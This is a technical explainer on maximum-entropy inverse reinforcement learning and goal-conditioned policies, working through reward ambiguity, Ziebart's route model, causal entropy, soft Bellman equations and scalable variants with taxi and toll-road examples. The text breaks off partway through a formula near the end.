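# Maximum entropy in inverse reinforcement learning and goal-reaching policies: what it does for generalisation and for inferring intent

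## What do demonstrations leave undecided, and what does entropy measure?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations of an agent's behaviour to infer what the agent wants. The agent might be a taxi driver or a person steering a robot arm. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action according to how much the agent wants it. A goal-conditioned policy instead starts with the goal. It is a single decision rule that takes a goal, such as the railway station, as an extra input and acts to reach it.

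In both cases, the evidence fits too many answers. A common remedy is the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 as a rule for choosing among probability distributions. Its users hope to recover the demonstrator's actual reward, and to get rewards and policies that still work on streets that aren't in the data.

### One driver, in symbols

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models drivers crossing a city, using GPS traces from Pittsburgh taxis, and this section uses the same encoding. A state is the road segment the car is on, and the map had over 300,000 of them. An action is a move through an intersection onto another segment. The dynamics give the probability of the next state for each state and action. The paper treats the road network as deterministic, so a driver who turns left always ends up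 in the left-hand street, though on an icy road the outcome would be a matter of chance. Each segment has a negative reward, representing the driver's time, fuel or stress, until the car reaches its destination, where these penalties stop.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to end, in this case one trip. To find how likely a trip is, start with the probability of its starting point, then multiply in, for every step, the probability of the action under the policy and the probability of the next state under the dynamics. The agent wants a high expected return, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define in essence as

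G(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, r the reward, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, three one-minute segments add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 minutes instead of 3. States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount together make up a Markov decision process. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high return under a known reward, while IRL tries to infer r from known trips.

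One reason to infer rewards from demonstrations is that people are bad at writing them down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, illustrates the difficulty by asking what you are optimising when you ride a bicycle.

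Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's driving without inferring a reward, using supervised learning to map states to actions. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) compare it with IRL on a robot that must cross a city quickly. The cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no example to follow at one the demonstrator never visited. Small errors make this worse because each one can take the robot further from the streets in the data. An IRL method might learn that the demonstrator prefers high speed limits and few stop signs, and those preferences apply to any street on the map.

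Economists also rely on inferred preferences to predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that historical data can hardly show what a tax cut would do. A team of economists estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute what would happen under other rates. Inferred preferences can answer that question if they are correct, whereas copying past behaviour could not.

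### What the trips do not settle

That proviso is hard to meet. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called the obstacle degeneracy. For any observed policy, there is a large set of reward functions under which that policy is optimal. The most awkward of these is a reward of zero everywhere. If every street has zero reward, all routes are equally good, so this reward function is consistent with any route a driver takes.

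Even unlimited data would not resolve this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the rewards that fit the demonstrations the feasible set, and finds more than one reward in it under each of three standard models of the demonstrator, including an entropy-based one. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) again lists the all-zero reward among the rewards that fit.

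Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling the whole reward function, for example, changes no driver's best route. Gleave and Toyer separate such cases from differences between rewards that do change the best policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. Generalisation depends on the reward in those states, which the data leave undecided. Suppose the driver has never come near the toll bridge. A reward on which tolls barely matter and one on which they are ruinous fit the recorded trips equally well, but they lead to opposite choices about the bridge when the tunnel is closed.

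Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward, at least for imitation. They describe each state by a list of features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s), with the weights w unknown. The expected return of a policy is then w·μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

is the policy's feature counts: so many miles of motorway, so many left turns. If the learner's counts lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its return lies within ε of the demonstrator's too, whatever the true weights are, so long as their sizes add up to no more than 1.

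Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats until the margin shrinks to ε. The final behaviour may be a mixture, which picks one policy by a weighted coin toss before departure and follows it for the whole trip. How many demonstrations suffice depends on the number of features, not the number of streets. Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that the algorithm need not recover the demonstrator's reward.

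Feature matching need not recover the demonstrator's behaviour either. Suppose that three routes cross a city. The motorway route has 10 miles of motorway and no local road, the back route has 6 miles of local road and no motorway, and the mixed route has 5 miles of motorway and 3 of local road. A driver's trips average 5 motorway miles and 3 local miles. The driver might always take the mixed route, or might alternate between the other two and never take it. Any blend of those two habits gives the same averages. If the reward is −1 per motorway mile and −2 per local mile, all of these drivers average −11 per trip, and with other weights their averages would still be equal. The difference between them doesn't matter for average reward, but it does matter for predicting where the car will be tomorrow. Ziebart and colleagues objected that feature matching came with no method for choosing among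 the candidates.

Demonstrations can also leave the goal undecided. If a car crosses a bridge, passes the hospital and stops at the market, the driver may have been going to the market, or may have meant to visit the hospital and found the car park full. Gammelli and colleagues describe how to train a goal-conditioned policy on recorded trajectories by labelling each one with an outcome, which can be its final state or a state it passed through, and training the policy to reproduce the recorded actions given that label. This ambiguity is useful for training, since one trip serves as an example of how to reach the bridge, the hospital and the market. But it is also what makes the driver's intent hard to infer, because a state on the path looks the same whether the driver wanted to be there or merely had to pass through it. Gammelli and colleagues expect goal-conditioned policies to generalise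 better to unseen goals than policies that imitate reward-driven demonstrations. Their argument rests on the structure of the method, which gives a reason to test the claim but doesn't replace testing it.

### Breaking the tie

Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Later maximum-margin methods refined this idea, but Ziebart and colleagues point out that they work poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, as happens whenever the driver is imperfect. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used a Bayesian method that combines prior knowledge with the demonstrator's actions to give a probability distribution over rewards, so the result still shows the ambiguity. Gleave and Toyer note a practical limitation of the Bayesian approach, which by 2022 had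 worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small, discrete ones.

The maximum-entropy remedy needs a measure of uncertainty first. For a distribution that gives probability pᵢ to outcome i, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because its result is rarely a surprise, and a coin with two heads has none. (Much of the IRL literature uses natural logarithms, which multiplies all these values by 0.69 and changes nothing else.)

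In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that satisfy what is known. He called it "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". *Honesty in Inference* (2004), American Scientist's review of his posthumous book, explains that this choice is attractive because the distribution does not imply more than you know.

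In the three-route example, the known facts are the averages, 5 motorway miles and 3 local miles. Always taking the mixed route matches these averages and has an entropy of 0 bits. An even split between the motorway and the back streets also matches them and has 1 bit. Taking each route on a third of the trips matches them too and has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. This is the highest entropy of any distribution that matches the averages, so the principle selects it.

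Reading that as a discovery about the driver would be a mistake, because the driver may have taken the mixed route every day for ten years. The list of routes would have made this habit obvious, but the analyst kept only two averages. Jaynes held that the results are the best estimates one could have made from the available information, whether or not they agree with experiment. A conflicting experiment therefore does not refute the principle, but the principle also cannot establish that its conclusions about anyone's intent are correct.

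A second defence of maximum entropy does not rely on the idea of honesty. Gleave and Toyer describe it as a game in which a forecaster assigns probabilities to the routes and an adversary chooses the driver's true habits, subject only to the known averages. The forecaster's penalty on each trip is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the route the driver takes. Assigning a third to each route gives a penalty of 1.58 bits per trip, whatever the adversary does. If the forecaster instead gives the mixed route a probability of one, the penalty is zero as long as the driver takes that route, but infinite the first time the driver takes the motorway. Maximum entropy minimises the worst-case penalty, but only when the driver's habits match the known averages, so the guarantee fails if those averages come from a few odd trips or if the city changes.

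### One phrase, three quantities

The phrase "maximum entropy" has at least three uses in this field, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

In IRL, maximum entropy is a rule for modelling a demonstrator. Ziebart and colleagues applied Jaynes's principle to the distribution over whole routes. The version that Gleave and Toyer call the most popular formulation of IRL maximises causal entropy, which is the randomness of each action given what the agent knows at that moment, added up over time. This amounts to treating the demonstrator as someone who wants a high return and also gets a bonus for randomising. Some such device is necessary because the optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process almost always picks one action in each state, as Rawat and Rust explain, and real drivers don't behave like that. With the bonus, the model can treat a departure from the best route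 as a random mistake.

Econometricians instead model the same departure as a deliberate choice, based on something the observer could not see, such as an errand or a queue ahead. Rawat and Rust show that, under a standard assumption about those hidden influences, the two accounts lead to the same formula for the choice probabilities. Someone using the model to infer intent therefore cannot tell from a good fit to the data whether the driver made a mistake or had a reason.

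In reinforcement learning, "maximum entropy" usually means adding a bonus for random action while training a policy. The designer already has a reward, so no demonstrator is needed. At every step, the designer adds to that reward β times the entropy of the policy's action choice in the current state. A higher β, called the temperature, makes behaviour more random. In soft Q-learning, a 2017 method that Rawat and Rust discuss, the bonus keeps every feasible action in use, so the learner continues exploring instead of settling early on one behaviour. Whether such a policy also copes better when conditions change after training is a separate question that needs its own experiments.

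The remaining use of entropy, which we can call coverage entropy, measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits over states or its practice over goals. It can differ completely from the randomness of the agent's actions, which policy entropy measures. A car that repeats a fixed route covering every street once per lap has zero policy entropy because it makes no random choices, but its coverage is perfectly even. A driver who chooses turns uniformly at random inside a gated estate has the highest policy entropy the roads allow, but never sees the rest of the city.

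Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. If a model predicts taxi routes well, that supports the modelling rule, but it doesn't show whether a robot trained with an action bonus will keep its balance on a new floor. Even if the robot does keep its balance, that doesn't show that practice all over the city prepares a policy to find an address it was never trained to reach.

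## How does maximum entropy choose among behaviours that fit the demonstrations?

Suppose three routes to an airport have zero, one and two toll booths, and a group of drivers passes an average of half a booth per trip. The drivers might split evenly between the free route and the one-toll route, or they might take the free route three times in four and the two-toll route one time in four. An analyst who kept only the average may still need a probability for each route.

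Ziebart and colleagues derive those probabilities from Jaynes's maximum entropy principle. Their method is inverse reinforcement learning because the calculation produces a reward function.

### From an average to a reward

Write f(τ) for the feature counts of a trajectory τ, and f̄ for the demonstrators' average counts. The analyst looks for the probabilities p(τ) that

maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ)

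subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ p(τ) = 1

The standard tool for a maximum under constraints is the Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price on breaking a constraint. With prices w on the feature averages and λ on the total probability, the quantity to maximise becomes

−Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + w·(Σ p(τ) f(τ) − f̄) + λ(Σ p(τ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each single probability is zero. That gives −log p(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0, and therefore

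p(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(τ))

Z is the partition function, a sum over all trajectories that makes the probabilities add up to 1. w·f(τ) is a weighted sum of features, the same form that Abbeel and Ng assumed for the reward, so Ziebart and colleagues interpreted w as the reward weights. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is e (about 2.7) times as likely.

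The derivation introduces the weights as Lagrange multipliers, which make the averages match those in the demonstrations, without assuming anything about what the drivers want. Treating the weights as preferences is a further step. Gleave and Toyer call that step "(somewhat) justified" because the equations for the resulting policy closely resemble those of ordinary planning.

In the toll example, every booth has the same weight w. Writing x for exp(w), the three routes have unnormalised scores of 1, x and x². Their average number of tolls, (x + 2x²)/(1 + x + x²), has to equal 0.5, so 3x² + x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is x = 0.434, which gives w = −0.83. The table compares the result with the two habits from the start, with entropy measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

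| Distribution | No toll | One toll | Two tolls | Average tolls | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, free and one-toll | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Mostly free, sometimes two-toll | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Maximum entropy gives the two-toll route 12% of the trips, even though nobody may ever have driven it, because the average doesn't rule that route out.

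### Fitting the weights

An analyst could reach the same weights without ever mentioning entropy. Assume that trips follow the exponential formula, and look for the weights under which the recorded trips are most probable. This is maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a statistical model. The average log-probability of a recorded trip is

L(w) = w·f̄ − log Z(w)

Differentiating log Z gives the model's own expected feature counts, so the gradient is

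∇L(w) = f̄ − Σ p(τ) f(τ)

or observed counts minus expected counts. It is zero exactly when the averages match, which was the constraint in the entropy problem. The second derivative is minus the variance of the features under the model, so L has no false peaks where a hill-climbing search could get stuck.

Starting from w = 0, the model gives each toll route a third of the trips and predicts an average of 1 toll. The observed average is 0.5, so the gradient is −0.5. Adding the gradient to w gives w = −0.5 and lowers the predicted average to 0.68. The next two steps bring w to −0.68 and −0.76, with predicted averages of 0.58 and 0.54, and the search converges at w = −0.83. At that value, the average log-probability of a trip is −0.90, the negative of the highest entropy in the table.

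If the drivers never pay a toll, their average is 0, and the model can match it only by giving the toll routes no probability, which pushes the toll weight towards minus infinity. Ziebart and colleagues cite a remedy by Dudík and Schapire, in which the model only has to match each average to within a margin of error. Dudík and Schapire showed in 2006 that this is the same likelihood problem with a penalty on the size of the weights, heavier for features whose averages are less certain. The model then assigns a strong but finite aversion to a driver who avoided tolls on ten recorded trips.

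The likelihood version can also be used with rewards that aren't weighted sums of features, such as the output of a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the feature-matching argument no longer supports the method in that case, although the method still appears to work well in practice.

### Doing it without listing the routes

The number of routes through a city grows exponentially with the length of the trip, so there are too many to list. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by computing a separate Z(s) for each road segment s, which is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of every way to finish the trip from s.

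1. Choose starting weights and compute each segment's reward, r(s) = w·φ(s).
2. Set Z to 1 wherever a trip can end, and work backwards. For each segment s and turn a, compute Z(s, a) = exp(r(s)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′), summing over the possible next segments s′. Then add up the turns: Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a). Repeat for a large, fixed number of rounds.
3. Turn the results into a policy, π(a | s) = Z(s, a) / Z(s).
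4. Place the car at its starting point and follow the policy and the dynamics forward, recording at each time step the probability that the car is on each segment.
5. Add these probabilities over time to get the expected visits to each segment, and multiply by the segments' features to get the expected counts.
6. Move the weights a small step in the direction of observed minus expected counts, and return to step 2 until the two agree.

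Suppose the two toll routes share a road with one booth, after which one route exits and the other continues to a second booth. At the fitted weight, passing a booth multiplies a route's score by 0.434. Working backwards, Z at the split is 1 for the exit plus 0.434 for continuing, or 1.434. At the start, the toll road is therefore worth 0.434 × 1.434 = 0.623, against 1 for the free road, so the policy takes the free road with probability 1/1.623 = 0.616, as in the table. Going forwards, the car passes the first booth on 38.4% of trips and the second on 11.6%. These add up to an average of 0.5 tolls per trip, the same as the drivers paid.

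Z can be infinite because drivers can circle a block any number of times. If there are two ways around the block and each lap has a reward of −0.5, routes with one more lap add 2 × exp(−0.5), or about 1.21, times as much to Z, so the sum grows without limit even though every segment has a negative reward. Ziebart and colleagues say this can't happen at the entropy-maximising weights, as long as all the recorded trips reached their destinations in finitely many steps.

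### Whole routes against single turns

Earlier probabilistic methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian one, modelled the choice of each action separately. In these models, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)), where Q\* is the return of the best route that begins with that action. Other routes that begin with the same action do not affect its probability.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with a small map that has three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share a first street and then split. At A, the action-by-action model gives each of the two possible first streets 50%. The route with its own first street therefore gets 50%, while the other two get 25% each. On the way back from B to A, the forks come in different places, so the probabilities change even though the routes are the same and still equally good. The maximum-entropy model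 gives each route a third in both directions. In the backward pass, the shared street has a Z of 2 because two routes lead from it to B, and the other street has a Z of 1.

Branching can even lead the action-by-action model to give a worse route the highest probability. If the route that runs on its own earns 0.3 units less reward than each of the other two, that model still gives it 43%, and each of the better routes 29%. The maximum-entropy model gives it 27%, and each of the better routes about 36.5%. Statisticians call this effect of branching label bias, a name that comes from models that assign labels to words in a sentence.

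*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, notes that fitting the action-by-action model can get stuck at a local optimum, and that the resulting weights come with no performance guarantee. The maximum-entropy model also predicted routes better on the Pittsburgh taxi trips, although counting whole routes causes problems when two of them are nearly the same.

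### When part of the outcome is chance

So far, a turn has always led where the driver intended, but actions can also have random outcomes. A choice between a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays +2 or −2 with equal chance has three possible trajectories: the sure thing, a win and a loss. If payoffs didn't matter, the distribution with the highest entropy would give each trajectory a probability of one third, and so would gamble two-thirds of the time. It would favour the gamble only because the gamble's outcome is random. Gleave and Toyer describe this as a bias towards actions with uncertain outcomes.

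Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 model deals with chance by an approximation. If someone fixed the outcome of every possible action in advance, the world would be deterministic and the exponential formula would apply. Averaging over all such worlds is intractable, so they assumed that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour, and arrived at

p(τ) ∝ exp(w·f(τ)) × Π P(s′ | s, a)

where the product runs over the steps of the trajectory. With the payoff as the reward, the sure thing has a score of exp(0) = 1. The gamble has ½ exp(2) + ½ exp(−2) = 3.76. This trajectory formula therefore predicts that people will gamble 3.76/4.76 = 79% of the time, on a bet that is worth nothing on average. It also assigns 77.6% to winning and 1.4% to losing, as if the coin came up the right way 98 times in 100. No policy could produce that.

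Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the trajectory formula without approximation. They start from a reference distribution q(τ) that contains only the dynamics. Among the distributions that match the feature counts, they then find the one closest to q in Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(τ)(log p(τ) − log q(τ)), and this gives the trajectory formula. Their derivation makes it easier to see why the coin comes out unfair. The search covers every distribution over trajectories, including those with an unfair coin, which the divergence penalises but doesn't rule out.

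Snoswell and colleagues also found that the 2008 algorithm only approximates the formula's visit frequencies when outcomes are random, and say that the original authors confirmed this. In the gamble, step 3 gives a 79% chance of betting, but step 4 then applies the coin's real odds, so the expected frequency of winning is about 39.5% instead of the formula's 77.6%. They supply an exact algorithm and report that it learns better rewards than the approximate ones. But the formula is still an unrealistic model of a gambler, even when computed exactly.

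The consequences are worse for inferring intent. Let w be the unknown weight that a person puts on money, and suppose that they take the gamble half the time. The gamble's score is now ½ exp(2w) + ½ exp(−2w), which is larger than 1 unless w is zero. An even split therefore fits the trajectory formula only if the person doesn't care about money, and no value of w fits someone who gambles less than half the time. Yet a person who cares a great deal about money and judges bets by their average payoff would have no reason to prefer either option.

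### Causal entropy and the soft Bellman equations

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved the problem by maximising causal entropy instead of the entropy of whole trajectories. In symbols, causal entropy is

H(A‖S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

If the policy depends only on the current state, the causal entropy is the expected value of −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ). The entropy of whole trajectories also includes the entropy of the state transitions, so using causal entropy alone gives the policy no credit for randomness in those transitions. Causal entropy also differs from ordinary conditional entropy, which would condition each action on the whole sequence of states, including future ones, as though a driver knew before braking whether the car was going to skid.

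Snoswell and colleagues' derivation leads to the causal model if the search is restricted to distributions that some policy could produce under the true dynamics. The dynamics then cancel in log p(τ) − log q(τ), leaving Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is minus the causal entropy. Both models therefore minimise the same divergence, but the causal model must keep the true transition probabilities.

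For given weights, the causal problem is to find the policy that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) ]

which is the expected return plus an entropy bonus. It can be solved from the last decision backwards. In the final state there is no future to consider, so the policy only has to maximise Σ π(a)(r(a) − log π(a)), with the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero, as before, makes π(a) proportional to exp(r(a)). Putting this back into the sum gives the value of being in that state, log Σ exp(r(a)). The decision before it has the same form, except that each action now brings its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to. Repeating the argument all the way back gives the soft Bellman equations:

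Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over the actions a

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of the state, and π is the soft-optimal policy. In the ordinary Bellman equation (1957), V(s) is the largest of the Q values. Here it is the logarithm of their summed exponentials. This softened maximum is noticeably higher than the ordinary one only when other actions are nearly as good as the best. Two actions worth 0 each give a V of log 2 = 0.69, where the ordinary maximum would be 0, but an action worth 0 and another worth −5 give only 0.007.

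With a temperature β on the entropy bonus, the equations become V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β) and π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). As β approaches zero, the softened maximum approaches the ordinary maximum. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour alone can't distinguish a strong preference pursued carelessly from a weak one pursued carefully. The derivations by Ziebart and colleagues and by Gleave and Toyer fix β at 1.

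In the gamble, Q is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0 for the bet and 0 for the sure thing, so the policy chooses each 50% of the time. This is true for any weight on money, so under the causal model the person's choice gives no information about how much they care about it. Under the trajectory formula, the bet is worth log(½ exp(2) + ½ exp(−2)) = 1.32. The two models differ only in whether they average over chance before or after taking exponentials. When the dynamics are deterministic, there is nothing to average, so V(s) = log Z(s) and both models give the same answers. This is why the distinction made no difference on the Pittsburgh map.

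(Anyone working from *Human Behavior Modeling* should check its equation for random dynamics. The printed version has Z(s′) where the 2010 equations have log Z(s′), and without the logarithm it doesn't reduce to the deterministic case.)

Fitting hardly changes, except that the soft Bellman equations replace the backward pass in step 2. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the gradient is still the observed feature counts minus the expected ones.

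Gleave and Toyer give an example adapted from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a long but certain path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Under the trajectory formula, the agent prefers the shortcut if it discounts later rewards heavily enough, even though the certain path always has the higher expected return.

Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 paper also compared the two models' predictions in a simulated game of pursuit. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, each wanting to meet or avoid the others to some degree. Moves failed at random, in some cases up to 80% of the time. The agents followed optimal policies computed for randomly chosen planning horizons, so neither model had generated the behaviour it was predicting. After training on five sequences of 40 steps, the causal model consistently predicted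 the agents' next actions better than the trajectory formula did. The test covered only six settings of the game, but it is directly relevant because chance could interfere with almost every move.

### The worst-case guarantee

One reason to choose the distribution with the highest entropy is that it minimises the worst-case logarithmic penalty in the forecasting game described earlier. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, credit this result to Flemming Topsøe, who published it in 1979, and give a short proof for the case where the known facts are averages.

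Under the maximum-entropy forecast, the penalty for a trip is log Z − w·f(τ), which for the airport routes is 0.48 plus 0.83 per toll. If the drivers average half a toll, the average penalty is 0.48 + 0.42 = 0.90 nats, whatever mixture of routes produced that average, so both habits in the table give 0.90. Another forecast that also averages half a toll, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, has an average penalty of 0.86 if the drivers split evenly between the free and one-toll routes, but 0.96 if they use only the free and two-toll routes. No forecast can have a worst case below 0.90, because the drivers' true habits might be the maximum-entropy distribution itself, and then even a perfect forecast has an average penalty equal to that distribution's entropy, which is 0.90.

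Ziebart and colleagues extended the guarantee to random dynamics in 2010, for a forecaster who predicts each action from what has happened so far. It carries over because, in the soft Bellman equations without discounting, the log-probability of each action is the reward plus the expected next V minus the current V. Over a whole trip, all the V terms except the first cancel on average, so the expected penalty is V(s₀) − w·f̄, which again depends only on the averages. The trajectory formula doesn't have this guarantee when the dynamics are random.

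Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether people should maximise entropy, and they warn that preparing for the worst case has problems of its own. They say the logarithmic penalty is clearly right in some settings, such as data compression and certain kinds of gambling. Other penalties lead to other definitions of entropy, and so to other forecasts. For a robot that has to stay out of a pedestrian's way, for instance, some prediction errors may matter much more than others.

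The guarantee covers only predictions, given the chosen features, so w may not reflect what the drivers care about. Suppose a driver doesn't mind tolls. She takes the free route three days in four, and on the fourth takes the two-toll route because a colleague who needs a lift lives along it. Her average is half a toll, so the method infers an aversion of −0.83 per toll. It also predicts that she takes the one-toll route on 27% of days, though she never takes it. The forecast penalty is 0.90 nats per trip, whereas someone who knew her habits could get it down to 0.56. None of this violates the theorem. An analyst could predict her trips much better by adding "passes the colleague's house" as a feature, but would first have to think of it.

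Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, combines this guarantee with Abbeel and Ng's earlier performance guarantee, which requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the chosen features.

In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested performance on a simulated helicopter. The demonstrations were five imperfect flights by a hovering controller with noise added to its actions. A maximum-margin method did poorly because no cost function made flights like these optimal. The causal model is built to match the demonstrator's average cost. The best controller for the cost function it learned was never worse than the demonstrations on the true cost, and was often better. They attribute this result to the quadratic form of the costs, so it won't necessarily hold for other tasks.

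They also tried the method on a simulated garage, where intent was harder to infer. A mechanic tests and replaces parts until a car starts, and each action costs the owner money, earns the mechanic a profit and takes time. An honest mechanic might keep the owner's bill low, an overbooked one might hurry, and a less ethical one might seek profit. The causal model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. The published scores measure those predictions, not whether the learned weights could be used to distinguish an honest mechanic from a greedy one.

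## How is the method computed at scale, and what does entropy contribute there?

The backward pass that gives the partition function Z visits every state, and the analyst has to repeat it after each change to the reward weights. That works for a road map, but a robot arm with seven joints has continuous states that can't be listed. Dividing each joint's range into only 100 positions gives 100⁷, or a hundred trillion, combinations, without counting joint speeds. The arm's dynamics may also be unknown, and the backward pass can't be run without them.

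### Four ways around the partition function

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) keeps the exact calculation and changes only the reward, from a weighted sum of features to the output of a neural network. The gradient keeps almost the same form. For each state, the algorithm subtracts the model's expected visits from the demonstrator's and backpropagates the difference through the network. The network can then learn its own features, but every update still sweeps the whole state space.

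Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from samples instead. If some sampler produces M trajectories, each with probability q(τ), then

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(r(τ)) / q(τ)

Dividing by q corrects for how often the sampler picks each route, a technique called importance sampling. In the airport example, the three routes had scores of 1, 0.434 and 0.188, so Z is 1.62. Suppose the sampler picks the free route 98% of the time and each toll route 1%. A free trip then contributes 1/0.98 = 1.02 to the average, and a one-toll trip contributes 43. In 82% of samples of ten trips, every trip is free and the estimate is 1.02, which is far too low. A sampler that followed the maximum-entropy distribution would avoid this error, because each trip would contribute exactly 1.62, but that distribution is what the analyst is trying to find.

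Guided cost learning therefore alternates between training the sampler on the current reward plus an entropy bonus and using the sampler's trajectories to update the reward. Finn and colleagues used it to teach a real robot to place dishes in a rack and to pour from one cup into another. The entropy bonus keeps the sampler's trajectories varied. Without randomness, the sampler would repeat one trajectory, and the estimate of Z would leave out all the others.

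*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) avoids computing Z. A classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from the policy's, while reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce states and actions that the discriminator mistakes for the demonstrator's. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying objective as a measure of the difference between the two sets of states and actions, combined with a causal-entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon set the weight on that bonus to zero in all but one of their test environments, so GAIL's early success is weak evidence that entropy helps. GAIL is also an awkward source of rewards, because once the policy imitates perfectly, the discriminator outputs 50% everywhere and no longer favours any action. A later variant, Adversarial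 IRL (AIRL), restructures the discriminator so that a reward can be extracted from it.

Garg and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, learned the soft Q-values directly. The soft Bellman equation, run backwards, gives the reward that goes with any set of Q-values:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) | s, a ]

On the toll road, Q is −0.47 at the entrance and V is 0.36 at the split, so the first booth's reward is −0.47 − 0.36 = −0.83, as before. The only remaining sum is inside V, over the actions available in one state. The disadvantage, as Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, is that Q mixes the reward with the dynamics, so errors can arise when the dynamics change.

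### Routes for Google Maps

The largest published deployment again used planning on a road map. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues at Google worked with hundreds of millions of states and a similar number of recorded trips. They compressed the road graph, divided the world into regions and trained on the regions in parallel.

Even so, a maximum-entropy policy was slow to compute, because it has to consider every way of finishing the trip. An ordinary shortest-path planner is fast but finds only the best one. Receding Horizon Inverse Planning uses the slower random policy for a chosen number of steps and the faster planner for the rest of the journey. With a horizon of one step, this is the action-by-action model whose probabilities depend on how the streets branch. With an unlimited horizon, it is maximum entropy. An engineer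 can therefore choose how much computation to spend on entropy by setting the horizon.

The new system raised the share of trips on which the driver's route exactly matched the suggested one by 16 to 24% relative to the existing system. If half of all trips had matched before, 58% to 62% would match afterwards. That is a large gain for a mature product, but it is a gain in prediction accuracy, and it reflects the whole system rather than the random steps alone.

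### Smaller steps for the reward

Adversarial training is unstable because the reward and the policy keep reacting to each other. Some later methods, including one called ML-IRL, replaced the full reinforcement-learning run between reward updates with a single round of policy improvement. Chen and colleagues add a limit on how far the reward may move at each update. They prove that the likelihood of the demonstrations after an update is at least

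(an approximation that holds the old policy fixed) − C × (the largest change in any reward)

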